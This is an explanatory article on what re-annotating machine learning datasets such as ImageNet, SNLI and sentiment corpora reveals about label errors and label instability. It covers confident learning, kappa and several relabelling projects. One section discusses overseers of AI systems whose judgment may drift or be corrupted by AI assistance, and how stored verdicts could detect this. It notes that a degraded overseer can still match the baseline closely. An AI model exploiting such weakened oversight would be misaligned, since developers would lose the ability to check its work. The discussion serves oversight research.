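# What re-annotation of machine learning datasets reveals about label instability

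## How datasets get their labels and what re-annotation does

Most machine learning datasets consist of items with labels, such as a photograph labeled with the name of an object in it, a film review labeled "positive", or a pair of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second. Developers use the labels to train a model, adjusting it until its answers match them, and to test it, counting how many of its answers on unseen items agree with the labels. People labeled the items in the classic datasets, usually once. The creators collected one or a few judgments per item, often settled disagreements by majority vote, and published the result. That result is the item's original label, and later users mostly treat it as the truth.

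Re-annotation means labelling a dataset's items again. The new labels often differ from the old ones, for largely unrelated reasons. Some original labels are label errors, which are wrong under the dataset's own definitions and instructions. Some items have more than one right answer, or competent people read them differently, and researchers call the resulting spread of labels human label variation. People also sometimes label the same item differently when they see it again. Which of these a re-annotation detects depends on how the original labels were produced and what the researchers changed for the re-annotation.

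### ImageNet: the search term comes first

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the object they contain. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts from general to specific. They entered each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. When a concept's definition contained a word from its parent concept, they also searched with that word added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten image search results was correct at the time, so they collected over 10,000 candidates per concept and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to remove the incorrect ones.

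The workers saw a set of candidate images and a definition of one concept, and picked the images that contained it, regardless of clutter or other objects. The number of votes an image needed varied by concept. For each concept, at least ten workers voted on each image in a sample, and the team used those votes to estimate how likely an image with a given tally was to contain the concept. Two votes in favour and none against gave a confidence of 0.97 that an image contained a cat, but only 0.83 that it contained a Burmese cat, so the candidate images for Burmese cats went to more voters.

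The best-known part of ImageNet is the subset used for an annual contest, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues followed the same labelling procedure for this subset, as they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's search terms fixed the label before anyone looked at the image. Workers could only accept or reject that label, and they did not know what the other 999 categories were. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, so a worker shown one breed's name and a photograph of a similar dog had little reason to reject the label. An image with several objects could be accepted under whichever name the search engine returned it for.

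The creators checked their work. Deng and colleagues asked an independent group to verify images from 80 concepts and found 99.7% correct. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images themselves and found five errors, which also means about 99.7% were correct. But checking whether the assigned label fits the picture nearly repeats the question the workers had already answered. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had their annotators look for objects from the whole list of categories, and estimated that about 12% of the labels in the validation set were wrong.

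### SNLI and MNLI: writing a sentence to fit a label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how workers wrote the hypotheses for the Stanford corpus, SNLI. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true one and a sentence about pets sitting on a couch as the false one. Each label was therefore chosen before its sentence was written, and it records the writer's intention.

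Bowman and colleagues deliberately chose captions so that workers could assume both sentences described a single photographed scene. Without that assumption, a sentence reporting a boat lost in the Pacific and another reporting a boat lost in the Atlantic could be labeled in two ways. They contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they describe different ones, and the wording doesn't show which is meant. Using captions reduced this problem but did not remove it.

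About 2,500 workers produced the 570,152 sentence pairs in SNLI. Bowman and colleagues then had roughly 10% of the pairs re-annotated by four more people each, from a pool they eventually restricted to about 30 trusted workers. These four labels and the writer's own made five votes, and any label with at least three became the "gold" label. About 2% of the re-annotated pairs had no such majority. In another 6.8% the majority disagreed with the writer, and all five votes agreed in only 58.3%. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. The pair received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so its gold label is "neutral".

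*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MNLI, a dataset built the same way as SNLI, with premises from ten genres including telephone calls, government documents and travel guides. Only the 40,000 development and test pairs got the four extra votes. The 392,702 training pairs have only the label their writer intended. The validation figures are almost the same as SNLI's, with unanimous agreement on 58.2% of pairs and the writer's label overruled on 5.6%. The researchers also labelled 1% of the validation pairs themselves and paid workers a dollar for each match. This guards against careless work, but it also gives workers a reason to prefer the reading they think the researchers expect.

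### Sentiment sets: stars and votes

Many sentiment datasets consist of reviews whose labels were converted from star ratings, without anyone labeling the text itself. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual rules. In a large set of IMDB film reviews, one to four stars out of ten count as negative and seven to ten as positive. On the five-star scales used by Yelp and Amazon, one and two stars count as negative, three as neutral, and four and five as positive.

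A rating applies to the film or the restaurant, and the text may express a different opinion, especially when the dataset holds only an excerpt. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, describes a critic who compared a film to swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine. The full review gave the film three stars out of five, so Rotten Tomatoes marked it "fresh", and an earlier dataset counted the excerpt as positive.

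Socher and colleagues relabelled those excerpts to make the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They cut 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The instructions described the task as highly subjective. The new labels record readers' impressions of the words instead of the writer's verdict on the film, so they can differ from the old labels without either being wrong.

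### The choices behind a re-annotation

When the same people re-annotate a dataset, researchers can measure self-agreement, or how often a person gives an item the same label the second time, while re-annotation by new people lets them measure agreement between people. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) sets out the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's corresponding terms: stability (the same person over time), reproducibility (different people) and accuracy (distance from a given standard). Researchers usually test stability by giving people some of their old items again after an interval. Krippendorff cautions that carelessness, distraction and a tendency to relax standards when tired can all affect the answers, so a changed answer need not reflect a changed view of the item.

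Re-annotation can change the question as well as the annotators. Potts and colleagues had five new workers label each development sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, replacing the original slider with four options: positive, negative, no sentiment, and mixed. Most positive and negative labels held, and only seven sentences switched between the two. Of the 229 sentences first labeled neutral, only 44 stayed neutral, while 121 became positive or negative, 39 became mixed, and 25 had no majority label. The slider may explain some of these changes, since three ratings can average out to neutral when some readers find a sentence positive and others negative. The workers, the number of votes, and the wording all changed at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

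Labeling instructions can also change partway through a project. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object in an image, but found that labels for objects a few dozen pixels wide depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then asked for objects that stand out at first glance instead. Recurring questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, led them to add a separate tag for toys, drawings and other likenesses.

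Re-annotation projects differ in which items they relabel. Volkov and colleagues are relabelling the entire ImageNet validation set, and Tsipras and colleagues drew 10,000 of its images at random, ten per category. Either design can support an estimate for the whole set. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) covers 625 categories and leaves out most fine-grained wildlife as too hard to annotate, so its figures apply to the easier part of ImageNet. Having people relabel only suspicious items takes less work. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which examines two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, proposes using language models to choose which items people should relabel first. This relies on evidence that the models rarely flag a correct formula as wrong, which the paper advises checking on a small sample before applying the method to a new dataset.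 The method works well for repairing a dataset but poorly for estimating how many errors it has, because the errors that the model misses are not counted.

Annotators can't keep 1,000 categories in mind, so the ImageNet projects all showed them suggestions from models. Volkov and colleagues list this as a limitation because the predictions may influence annotators' decisions. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, annotators did not see the outputs of the models under test.

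In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much existing marks influence reviewers. They had professional translators review error marks on machine translations without telling them whose marks they were. On Chinese–English texts, the translators kept 81.3% of their own earlier marks unchanged, 61.9% of a colleague's and 48.0% of an automatic system's. The researchers also added false marks where none of three earlier raters had found an error. They expected raters to remove almost all of these, but on average raters kept 12.8% in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and one rater kept 78.8%. No group re-marked its own work without seeing the earlier marks, so the 81.3% reflects both real consistency and the influence of seeing those marks.

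Showing raters the old marks also had benefits. Translators reviewing their own Chinese–English work added new marks equal to 30.1% of the old ones, and these mostly pointed to errors they had missed. Agreement between separate groups of raters also rose after the second pass.

| Re-annotation | People | Task | Items | Shown to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Four new workers per pair | Choose a label for a finished pair | About 10% of SNLI | The two sentences |
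| Potts and colleagues | Five new workers per sentence | Four options in place of a slider | About 1,100 treebank sentences | The sentence |
| Tsipras and colleagues | New crowd workers | The original yes-or-no question, then a choice among labels | 10,000 random ImageNet images | Candidate labels, mostly from models |
| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators | All objects that stand out, under revised definitions | All 50,000 validation images | Model predictions |
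| Riley and colleagues | The same translator or a colleague | Unchanged, but with editing allowed | News translations | The earlier marks |

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two sets of labels is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they match. This share can be high by chance when most items get the same label. Suppose two people check the same items and each labels 90% of them "fine" and the rest "faulty". If they assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would say "fine" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both would say "faulty" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would match on 82%.

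Kappa corrects for this. Write $P(A)$ for the observed agreement and $P(E)$ for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the two people agree on 85% of items, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Each has flagged 100 items as faulty, but they have only 25 of those in common, compared with 10 expected by chance. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

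SNLI's validators reached an overall kappa of 0.70, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two voters. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. Because SNLI's three labels are nearly balanced, chance agreement is about a third, so an overall kappa of 0.70 means that two votes on the same pair matched roughly 80% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also report that 89.0% of individual votes matched the gold label. This figure is higher partly because each vote helps decide the gold label.

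### Stored verdicts as a check on AI oversight

The same comparisons matter to people who supervise AI systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind list amplified oversight, in which people judge an AI system's work with help from AI, among the ways to build a model that does what its developers intend. That help may change the people doing the judging. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argues that even AI systems on our side could corrupt human values unintentionally. Machine learning systems go wrong on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are exempt. One proposed check is to store the early verdicts of an overseer (any person, panel or model whose verdicts developers use to judge or train an AI system) as a baseline, then have the overseer judge the same items again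 later. This is a re-annotation, so the design choices above apply. An overseer who can see the old verdicts will tend to repeat them, and revised instructions will change the verdicts even if nothing has been corrupted. The choice of measure also matters, because if nine in ten stored items have no faults, an overseer who has stopped noticing half of the faults will still match the baseline on 95% of items.

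## Label errors in sentiment and other benchmark datasets

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, count a label as an error only if the item has exactly one true label and the dataset gives it a different one. Their example comes from a collection of news stories in which annotators labeled names as people, places, organizations or miscellaneous. Someone labeled Durban, the South African city, as a person, which is wrong on any sensible reading of the story.

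Many doubtful labels are not errors by this test, because preferring another valid reading or different categories does not make a label wrong. In "They were visiting relatives", "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, so neither label is wrong. Klie and colleagues call such items ambiguous, but they do count a label as erroneous when annotators resolved the same ambiguity differently in similar places. In the news collection, for instance, "Wimbledon" is labeled a place in one article and "miscellaneous" in that article's headline.

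Hard items also differ from mislabeled ones in that their labels are correct, but people or models often miss them. The two are easy to confuse because a model that answers a mislabeled item correctly is also marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the labels of the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong with the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. Of the 1,833 images with a definite new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. Only 11% were hard in the ordinary sense, with a single, correctly labeled object that no classifier named.

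A label is wrong if it breaks the dataset's own definitions, but some datasets have none. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and budget, and its creators never published criteria for them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote criteria based on what each category mostly contained. Seven students then checked every label over about two years. By these criteria, about 10.5% were wrong: 5.2% of pages fit no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fit several.

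Some of those errors depend on close calls in the new criteria. In a first sample, scanned checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so Larson and Leach assigned checks to "budget". That made every check filed under "invoice" an error. The rule is a sensible way to make the dataset consistent, but those labels are less clearly wrong than the one for Durban. The "letter" category had the most errors, at 31%, mostly because of its boundary with "memo", which is frequently unclear according to the new criteria.

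### How confident learning picks suspects

Few teams can spend two years checking every label, so most audits use a model to choose which labels people should check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this with a method called confident learning on ten well-known datasets, six of images, three of text and one of audio.

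1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The prediction is a probability for each possible label.
2. For each label $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the items that carry the label $j$. Here $X_j$ is the set of those items and $\hat{p}(j;x)$ is the probability of label $j$ for item $x$:

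$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat{p}(j;x)$$

3. Count the items in a table, with a row for each given label $i$ and a column for each probable true label $j$. An item goes into column $j$ if $\hat{p}(j;x)$ is at least $t_j$. If several labels pass, the most probable one wins, and if none passes, the item stays out of the table.
4. Rescale the table so that each row matches the number of items with that label, and divide by the total. The cells where $i$ and $j$ differ add up to the estimated error rate $\rho$.
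5. Of the $n$ items in the dataset, flag the $\rho n$ whose given label has the lowest probability relative to its strongest rival.

The separate thresholds matter because a model may give higher probabilities to some labels than to others. Suppose a sentiment model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.9 on reviews labeled positive, but gives "negative" an average of only 0.7 on reviews labeled negative. If the model gives a review labeled positive a 0.75 probability of being negative, the review counts as probably negative because 0.75 is above the 0.7 average. A review labeled negative with a 0.75 probability of being positive does not count as probably positive, because 0.75 is below the 0.9 average.

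The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on an item's true class and not on the particular item. This simplification accounts for annotators being more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player, but not for blurred photographs making that mistake more likely.

### How five workers checked each flag

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, next to clear examples of the given label and of the label the model suggested. Each worker said whether the item matched the given label, the suggested one, both or neither. The team counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label. In the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items and scaled up the result.

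On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches. In the IMDb test set of 25,000 film reviews, the model flagged 1,310 and the workers confirmed 725, or 2.9% of the set. In the Amazon dataset of almost ten million product reviews, the model flagged about 533,000. The workers checked 1,000 of these and confirmed 732, which implies an error rate of 3.9%.

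The counting rule treats a label as an error unless at least three of the five workers confirm it, so reviews on which no answer reached three votes are included. Such splits account for 552 of the 725 IMDb errors and 430 of the 732 Amazon errors. In the remaining 173 and 302, most workers agreed on a different label, which is closer to what Klie and colleagues mean by an incorrect label. These cases make up about 0.7% of the IMDb test set and 1.6% of the Amazon reviews.

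Errors at these rates can affect which model looks best. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers, now outdated, on ImageNet's validation set. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but on just the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a different label, the order nearly reversed. On those images, a large network called NASNet ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first.

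The researchers then removed correctly labeled images at random to increase the share of mislabeled ones in the test set. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share rose from 2.9% to 9%. They attribute this to larger networks learning regular patterns in the labeling mistakes and repeating them.

This result may be biased. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, warn that cleaning a test set with one model may favor models that resemble it, and a ResNet-50 had picked out the suspected label errors in ImageNet. This could explain part of NASNet's fall, but it does not easily explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50, since the bias should have helped ResNet-50 most.

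### Why 3.3% is a lower bound

The 3.3% leaves out errors that the model missed. To estimate how many there were, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending 13 times as long on each as the workers had. The experts found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, the audit had missed errors in about 14% of all images, and ImageNet's total error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%.

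More than half of those missed cases were images that showed both the labeled object and another one, so the label was incomplete but not wrong. Without such cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, close to the 11.1% that Guo reports from the full relabeling. Confident learning had estimated 10.9%, which is roughly the right number of errors, but the experts upheld the original label on 59% of the images it flagged.

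The method misses errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern too. Some pages in RVL-CDIP are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements. A method that looks for disagreement between model and label would therefore not flag the placeholders labeled "advertisement".

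Confident learning's estimate of the error rate, before anyone checks the labels it flags, can be too low or too high. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares these estimates with known rates. On a set of small photographs with human labels, the method estimated 4.1% when the true rate was 5.2%. Where 19.7% of the labels had random errors, it estimated 22.9% because it also flagged correct labels.

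Manually checking a random sample avoids the problem of unflagged errors, but it may still give a low figure. Larson and Leach estimated from 16,000 training pages that 8.1% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong and another 1.7% of pages had several valid labels, for a total of 9.8%. The later review of the full training set put the total at 10.45%. They suggest that people who read a whole category see more of its borderline pages, and that some inconsistencies are visible only across many documents.

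### The same reviews, judged again

The 3.3% is a true minimum only if the workers were right about the items they confirmed. Chong and colleagues tested this for the sentiment data by having new workers judge the same 1,310 IMDb reviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. The original workers had averaged at most five seconds per review, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.13 for IMDb and 0.01 for Amazon.

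The new check asked the same question (is the review positive, negative, neutral or off-topic?) and used the same majority rule. It added a qualification test, hidden questions with known answers, limits on workers' countries and approval records, and a target wage of ten dollars an hour. The new workers averaged at least 12 seconds per review, half the time needed to read one at normal speed.

| Outcome for the flagged reviews | IMDb, first check | IMDb, second check | Amazon, first check | Amazon, second check |
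|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for a different label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Original label upheld | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |
| Total counted as errors | 725 | 541 | 732 | 510 |
| Kappa among the workers | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The number of errors fell by a quarter for IMDb, lowering the implied error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%, and by almost a third for Amazon, lowering it from 3.9% to 2.7%. The average across the ten datasets would fall only from 3.3% to 3.1%, because only these two were involved.

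The totals hide most of the instability because many reviews changed category in opposite directions. For Amazon, 328 reviews went from "error" to "original label upheld" and 106 went the other way, so the two checks disagreed on 43% of the reviews, with a kappa of only 0.12. For IMDb, they disagreed on 24%, with a kappa of 0.53. A majority chose a different label for 302 Amazon reviews in the first check and 357 in the second, but only 142 reviews were in both groups. The second check upheld the original label on 117 of the first 302.

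Chong and colleagues had experts label 100 of the reviews without seeing the original labels or the workers' answers. The experts agreed with one another on 79% of them. The second check was more accurate, matching the experts' conclusion on 72 reviews, compared with 52 for the first. Most of its mistakes were on the 17 reviews where its workers wrongly upheld the original label, so the true number of errors among the flagged reviews may be higher than the new totals.

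This is a problem for anyone who wants to use old verdicts as a baseline. Workers rejected 73% of the flagged Amazon labels in one check and 51% in the other, and the difference came from how the workers were screened and paid. If one panel had given both sets of verdicts a year apart, it would seem to have become much more willing to accept the labels.

Chong and colleagues raised the lower bound again with a better way of finding suspect labels. They trained language models on the labeled reviews and picked the 1,310 IMDb test reviews whose labels had the lowest probability under the models. Workers following the stricter protocol counted 909 of these as errors, compared with 541 on confident learning's list. At least 3.6% of the IMDb test set therefore fails the five-worker check. In 581 of the 909 reviews, however, no label received a majority of the workers' votes.

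### Mixed reviews and texts without sentiment

Those split votes suggest that many reviews have no single correct sentiment. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) looked at this directly in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*. They trained four classifiers, now long superseded, on six English datasets of news, tweets, short posts, and hotel, film and product reviews. They then read the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong and noted what might have made each one difficult.

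The original label was clearly incorrect for 277 sentences, or a quarter. Another 214 sentences expressed no sentiment, and 185 expressed mixed sentiment, though a sentence could be in more than one group. The share of wrong labels is well below the 61% that Guo found for ImageNet, but Guo's images had to be misclassified by 66 classifiers instead of four.

Most labels on mixed sentences are not errors. Barnes and colleagues judged the label completely wrong in only 34 of the 185. The datasets had labeled 45% of the mixed sentences neutral and the rest positive or negative. Within one dataset, this variation would be an inconsistency of the kind Klie and colleagues describe, but across six datasets with different instructions, some of it is legitimate. "Neutral" is a correct label for sentences without sentiment, but the hotel reviews had only two positive and two negative labels, so these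 sentences could not be labeled correctly there.

Much of the difficulty goes away when workers judge the sentiment toward particular words instead of the whole sentence, as they did for *YASO* (Orbach, Toledo-Ronen and colleagues, 2020). In a sentence about a useful dataset with a complex download procedure, the dataset gets "positive" and the procedure gets "negative". Workers could also choose "mixed" when the writer both praised and criticized the same thing, but they hardly ever reached high agreement on that label.

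They also relabeled 200 sentences from an older dataset that already had labels of this kind. Where the old and new labels covered the same thing, they matched in 134 cases and differed in 10. Another 20 labels appeared only in the older dataset, and the researchers judged eight of those to be errors. In one, a reviewer says a place is a bit more expensive than usual, "but then again, so is their food", and the food is labeled positive.

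Even with the narrower question, the workers' pairwise kappa ranged from 0.41 for film reviews to 0.62 for restaurant reviews. Mixed opinions about different things can't explain most of the remaining disagreement.

### Star ratings and other posts by the same author

Chong and colleagues had workers check review labels. In some of the reviews whose labels the workers rejected, the text contradicts the star rating. One IMDb review labeled positive calls the film a disappointment and its content "pretty horrible", though it praises the soundtrack. Another, labeled negative, ends by recommending the film. An Amazon review labeled neutral, which means the customer gave three stars, complains that a product is already wearing out.

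Whether these are label errors depends on what the label is for. "Positive" follows the dataset's own rule if the first reviewer meant to give the film seven stars or more, but it is a mistake by any standard if the reviewer clicked on the wrong number. The workers couldn't tell which happened because they saw only the text. They measured how often a reader would disagree with the stars, which is the right measure if the dataset is meant to test whether a model can read sentiment from text.

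Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* that a sentiment label should record what the author of a post thinks, which a single short post often doesn't reveal. They therefore collected two more posts by the same user on the same topic, and three of the researchers labeled the user's attitude from all three posts.

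For sentiment toward a topic, 28 of 120 labels changed (23.3%). For stance (whether the user is for or against something, such as legal abortion), 156 of 491 changed (31.7%). For hate speech, 37 of 76 changed (48.7%). However, the researchers had chosen only hate speech posts on which the original annotators disagreed, so that figure is weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

Xiao and colleagues count all of these changes as label errors, but the changes are of two kinds. Some of the original labels were wrong. Many posts with the hashtag "repealthe8th" were labeled as against legal abortion. The hashtag calls for repealing an amendment to the Irish constitution that restricted abortion, so people who used it supported legal abortion. The original annotators probably didn't know this. Other labels were guesses, because no one could reliably tell the writer's view from the single post.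 One post compares Al Gore's electricity use with that of an average American house, and the original annotators took its writer to be concerned about climate change. The writer's other posts mock climate policy, so the new label better reflects the writer's view.

The method also assumes that a user's attitude stays the same across posts up to two years apart. The researchers left out posts about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump because attitudes to politicians can change quickly during a campaign. On the remaining topics, a user's change of mind between posts could appear as a label error.

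## ImageNet and the problem of more than one correct label

A single sentiment label fits poorly when a review is mixed, and ImageNet has the same problem on a larger scale. Each photograph gets exactly one of 1,000 labels, but many photographs show several of the things those labels name, and some labels mean almost the same thing. So when a re-annotator disagrees with an original label, the label may be wrong, correct but incomplete, or correct under one definition of the class and wrong under another. In the last case, looking harder at the photograph will not settle the disagreement.

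### A mouse, a laptop and a tiger cat

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of a crowded desk labeled "computer mouse". The label is correct, but the photograph also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and the desk itself, and a model that predicts "monitor" gets no credit. Requiring the label to name the main object would not solve the problem, because it is hard to say which object that is.

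ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook". WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's categories, defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as a small, compact portable computer. Almost anything that fits one definition fits the other. Tsipras and colleagues found that the workers who originally checked the two classes had received overlapping Wikipedia links. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source model that matches images to text, on the training images, and it classified 45% of the "laptop" images as notebooks and only 36% as laptops. When a re-annotator changes one of these labels to the other, both labels are usually correct.

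The "tiger cat" class has all of these problems at once. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains wild cats from Central and South America, and tigers. The tigers are label errors on any reading, and ImageNet has a separate class for them. OpenCLIP classified 24% of the training images in "tiger cat" as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues accept as an estimate of the true share. The wild cats are less clearly errors, since people often call them tiger cats and WordNet has a second entry for that meaning. Most of the striped house cats also fit another ImageNet class, "tabby".

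Some ImageNet photographs went through the labelling process twice. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, identical in every pixel but each with a different label. ImageNet's creators had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so pairs with matching labels would be missing, and the 797 pairs can't show how often the process gives two different answers. For 331 of the training copies, Vasudevan and colleagues could look up all the labels that experts had accepted for the same photograph. The training label was among them in 219 cases (66%), so a different label was often still an acceptable one.

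The wording of the task matters as much as the definitions. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers ImageNet's original question, whether an image contains a given thing, about several candidate labels per image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for an image they thought showed a single object. The researchers then put the most popular candidates side by side and asked other workers to choose one label per object, and these workers chose far fewer labels. The original workers' approval of a label is therefore weak evidence that they would have preferred it to a similar one.

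### Four relabelling projects

Between 2020 and 2022, four teams relabelled parts of the validation set so that an image could have several labels. Each used models to suggest labels and people to judge the suggestions.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) chose six models from a pool of 19. Together, the six models' suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 test images. The models produced about seven suggested labels per image. Where all six models' predictions matched the original label, the team kept it without human review. Five crowd workers reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 images, answering yes, no or maybe for every suggested label. The team combined their answers using a statistical model that estimates each worker's error rate. Crowd workers are poor at telling species apart, so for animals the original label counted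 as a sixth vote. The team kept the 46,837 images that had at least one label and discarded the other 3,163.

Beyer and colleagues then tested how well the original labels predicted the new ones. They took the images where a model's answer differed from the original label and the new labels accepted only one of the two. The new labels usually matched the original label when the model was an early neural network, but usually matched the model's answer when it was one of the best models of 2020. If anything, the procedure favored the original labels. Half of the images kept theirs without review, and when people reviewed the rest by comparing several options side by side, the original label counted as a vote on images of animals.

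But the same models had also learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Photographs labeled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these photographs, but two of the strongest models matched it on 71%. This helps explain why gains in accuracy on the original labels became less informative. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the older half of the models, but only 0.51 among the newer half.

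Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked workers for the main object in each picture. Of their 10,000 images, 2,156 showed objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those, most workers named a main object other than the original label. For example, people usually see a military uniform as the main object in some photographs labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Models still gave the original label for such images much more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random.

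In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used trained people instead of crowd workers to label 40,000 images over a year. The images came from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had built by imitating ImageNet's procedure. For the 20,000 ImageNet images, a panel of three experts judged every distinct prediction made by 70 models. Five trained people also took the test themselves, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five.

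Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues tested a much larger model on those 20,000 images. Its predictions differed from the expert-approved labels on 676 of them. A panel of five reviewed each case, voting separately and then discussing any split. Sometimes one member had found evidence the others missed. In one photograph, the model predicted "taxi", but only the car's yellow color suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model and license plate design.

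The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the increase is somewhat overstated, because they never reviewed images on which the model had repeated a bad label. They then tested a second model. Earlier reviews had covered only the answers given by earlier models, so 198 of the second model's answers had never been judged. Of those, 92 were also correct or exposed a faulty label.

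### How ReImageNet relabelled the whole validation set

Volkov and colleagues call their relabelled validation set ReImageNet. Unlike Beyer and colleagues, they had people look at all 50,000 validation images, including those on which every model agreed with the original label.

The seven annotators were between 16 and 50 years old and had no expert knowledge of most of the subjects, though some were dog or car enthusiasts. Each practiced on classes chosen for their difficulty until the researchers were satisfied with the results. The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that the same person labelled, for instance, several similar snakes. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its photographs, wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table and raised unclear cases in a group chat.

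While labelling, annotators saw boxes that an object detector had drawn around likely objects, along with OpenCLIP's top 20 predictions and example pictures for each. Occasionally, the researchers gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results. Through these comparisons and the chat, the team kept finding cases that the rules did not cover, so it revised the rules partway through. Annotators are now reviewing the images again under the final rules, and Volkov and colleagues expect only small changes.

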